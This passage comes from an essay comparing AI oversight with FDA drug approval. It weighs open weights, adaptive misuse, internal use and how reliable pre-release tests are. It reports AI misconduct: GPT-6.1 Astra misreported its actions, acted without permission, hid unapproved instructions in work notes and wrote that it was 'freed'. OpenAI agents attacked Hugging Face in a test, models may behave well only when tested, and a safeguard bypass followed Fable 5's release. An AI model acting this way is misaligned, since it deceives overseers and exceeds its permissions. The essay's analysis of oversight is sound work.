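If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own computer, and the developer cannot log its use, repair it or withdraw it. The number of days in the formula therefore has no limit, whereas a recalled drug eventually runs out. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting sites to remove dangerous models, which would slow their spread, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies. Monitoring therefore cannot make up for missing tests of open models, and almost all the protection has to come before release. That protection would require international agreement. Hassabis wants his review to cover open and foreign models, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American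 body would compel Chinese developers to take part. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI safer than technical barriers do.

Deliberate misuse differs from a side effect because the people causing it adapt. The share of users who get forbidden help from a model can rise overnight if someone publishes a jailbreak, whereas patients' livers don't become more likely to react badly to a drug because the reaction is publicized. Criminals can also split a suspicious task between several accounts or switch to an open model that nobody monitors. A rate measured among ordinary users in the first month is therefore a poor forecast of misuse in the second. Restricting dangerous features to approved users, as a REMS does when it limits a drug to certified prescribers, addresses misuse more directly than counting incidents.

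Neither checks before release nor monitoring afterwards covers harm during a developer's internal use of a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so neither policy would have prevented the attack, although Financial Express connects it with Hinton's call for safety tests before release. Drug law covers this stage, because a company needs the FDA's permission before it tries a new drug on people. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of also requiring approval for large training runs, which regulators might be able to detect from the computing power involved. The Ada Lovelace Institute would start by requiring developers to notify the regulator.

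### How reliable tests before release are

A decisive pre-release review needs conclusive tests, and AI tests have one large advantage over clinical trials. By the rule of three, excluding a harm that occurs more than once in 10 million uses requires about 30 million test uses without a case. No drug company could recruit that many patients, but software can generate test conversations automatically. Anthropic ran more than four times that many chats with contractors before it discovered that its bioweapon filters were off.

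The calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble real use and the testers would recognise a harm. Thirty million harmless questions reveal little about what a determined attacker can get from a model. Carpenter and Ezell add that a model may have seen the test questions in its training data, which makes its answers look better than they should. They also say that training may lead an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in actual use. Drug testing doesn't have this problem, because a molecule cannot respond to being in a trial. If a model can recognise a test, repeating the test a million times does not make a good result more trustworthy. Researchers are trying to get around this by studying a model's internal workings, but in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell still considered it an open question whether these methods could reveal much about how large models behave.

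Fable 5 shows how hard it is to interpret a good test result. Before its release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards, and nobody found a method that worked broadly. Within days of the release, the government believed that someone had found a way around them. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said the tests had not failed, because they were never meant to show that the safeguards would stop every narrow bypass, which it suspects no current model can do. The episode suggests that a regulator would have to decide in advance how large a gap in the safeguards is too large.

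There is better evidence that tests can find a reason not to release a model. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that the model was more likely than earlier ones to misrepresent what it had done, and sometimes acted without the user's permission. During training, it also slipped unapproved instructions into notes summarising its work. In one note, it wrote that it was "freed" and answered to no one, which OpenAI described as extremely rare behaviour. According to ITHome's *“AI 教父”辛顿提议 AI 行业建立 FDA 式审批机制*, Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model had improved at long, difficult tasks but fell short in staying within its permissions and reporting its actions.

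If OpenAI had released the model and relied on monitoring, the problem would have been unusually hard to find, because a model that misreports its actions corrupts some of the evidence that monitoring depends on. But this one success in testing does not show how often tests miss such behaviour, because nobody can count the problems that no test revealed. A test result that reveals a problem is therefore more informative than one that reveals none. Similarly, drug regulators have reason to suspect a risk in people when a drug harms animals, but they cannot treat clean animal tests as proof that a drug is safe.

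A pre-release gate can block a model that fails a test without certifying that a model that passes is safe, and monitoring can continue for those that pass. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, but a competitor could have released a model with the same test results.
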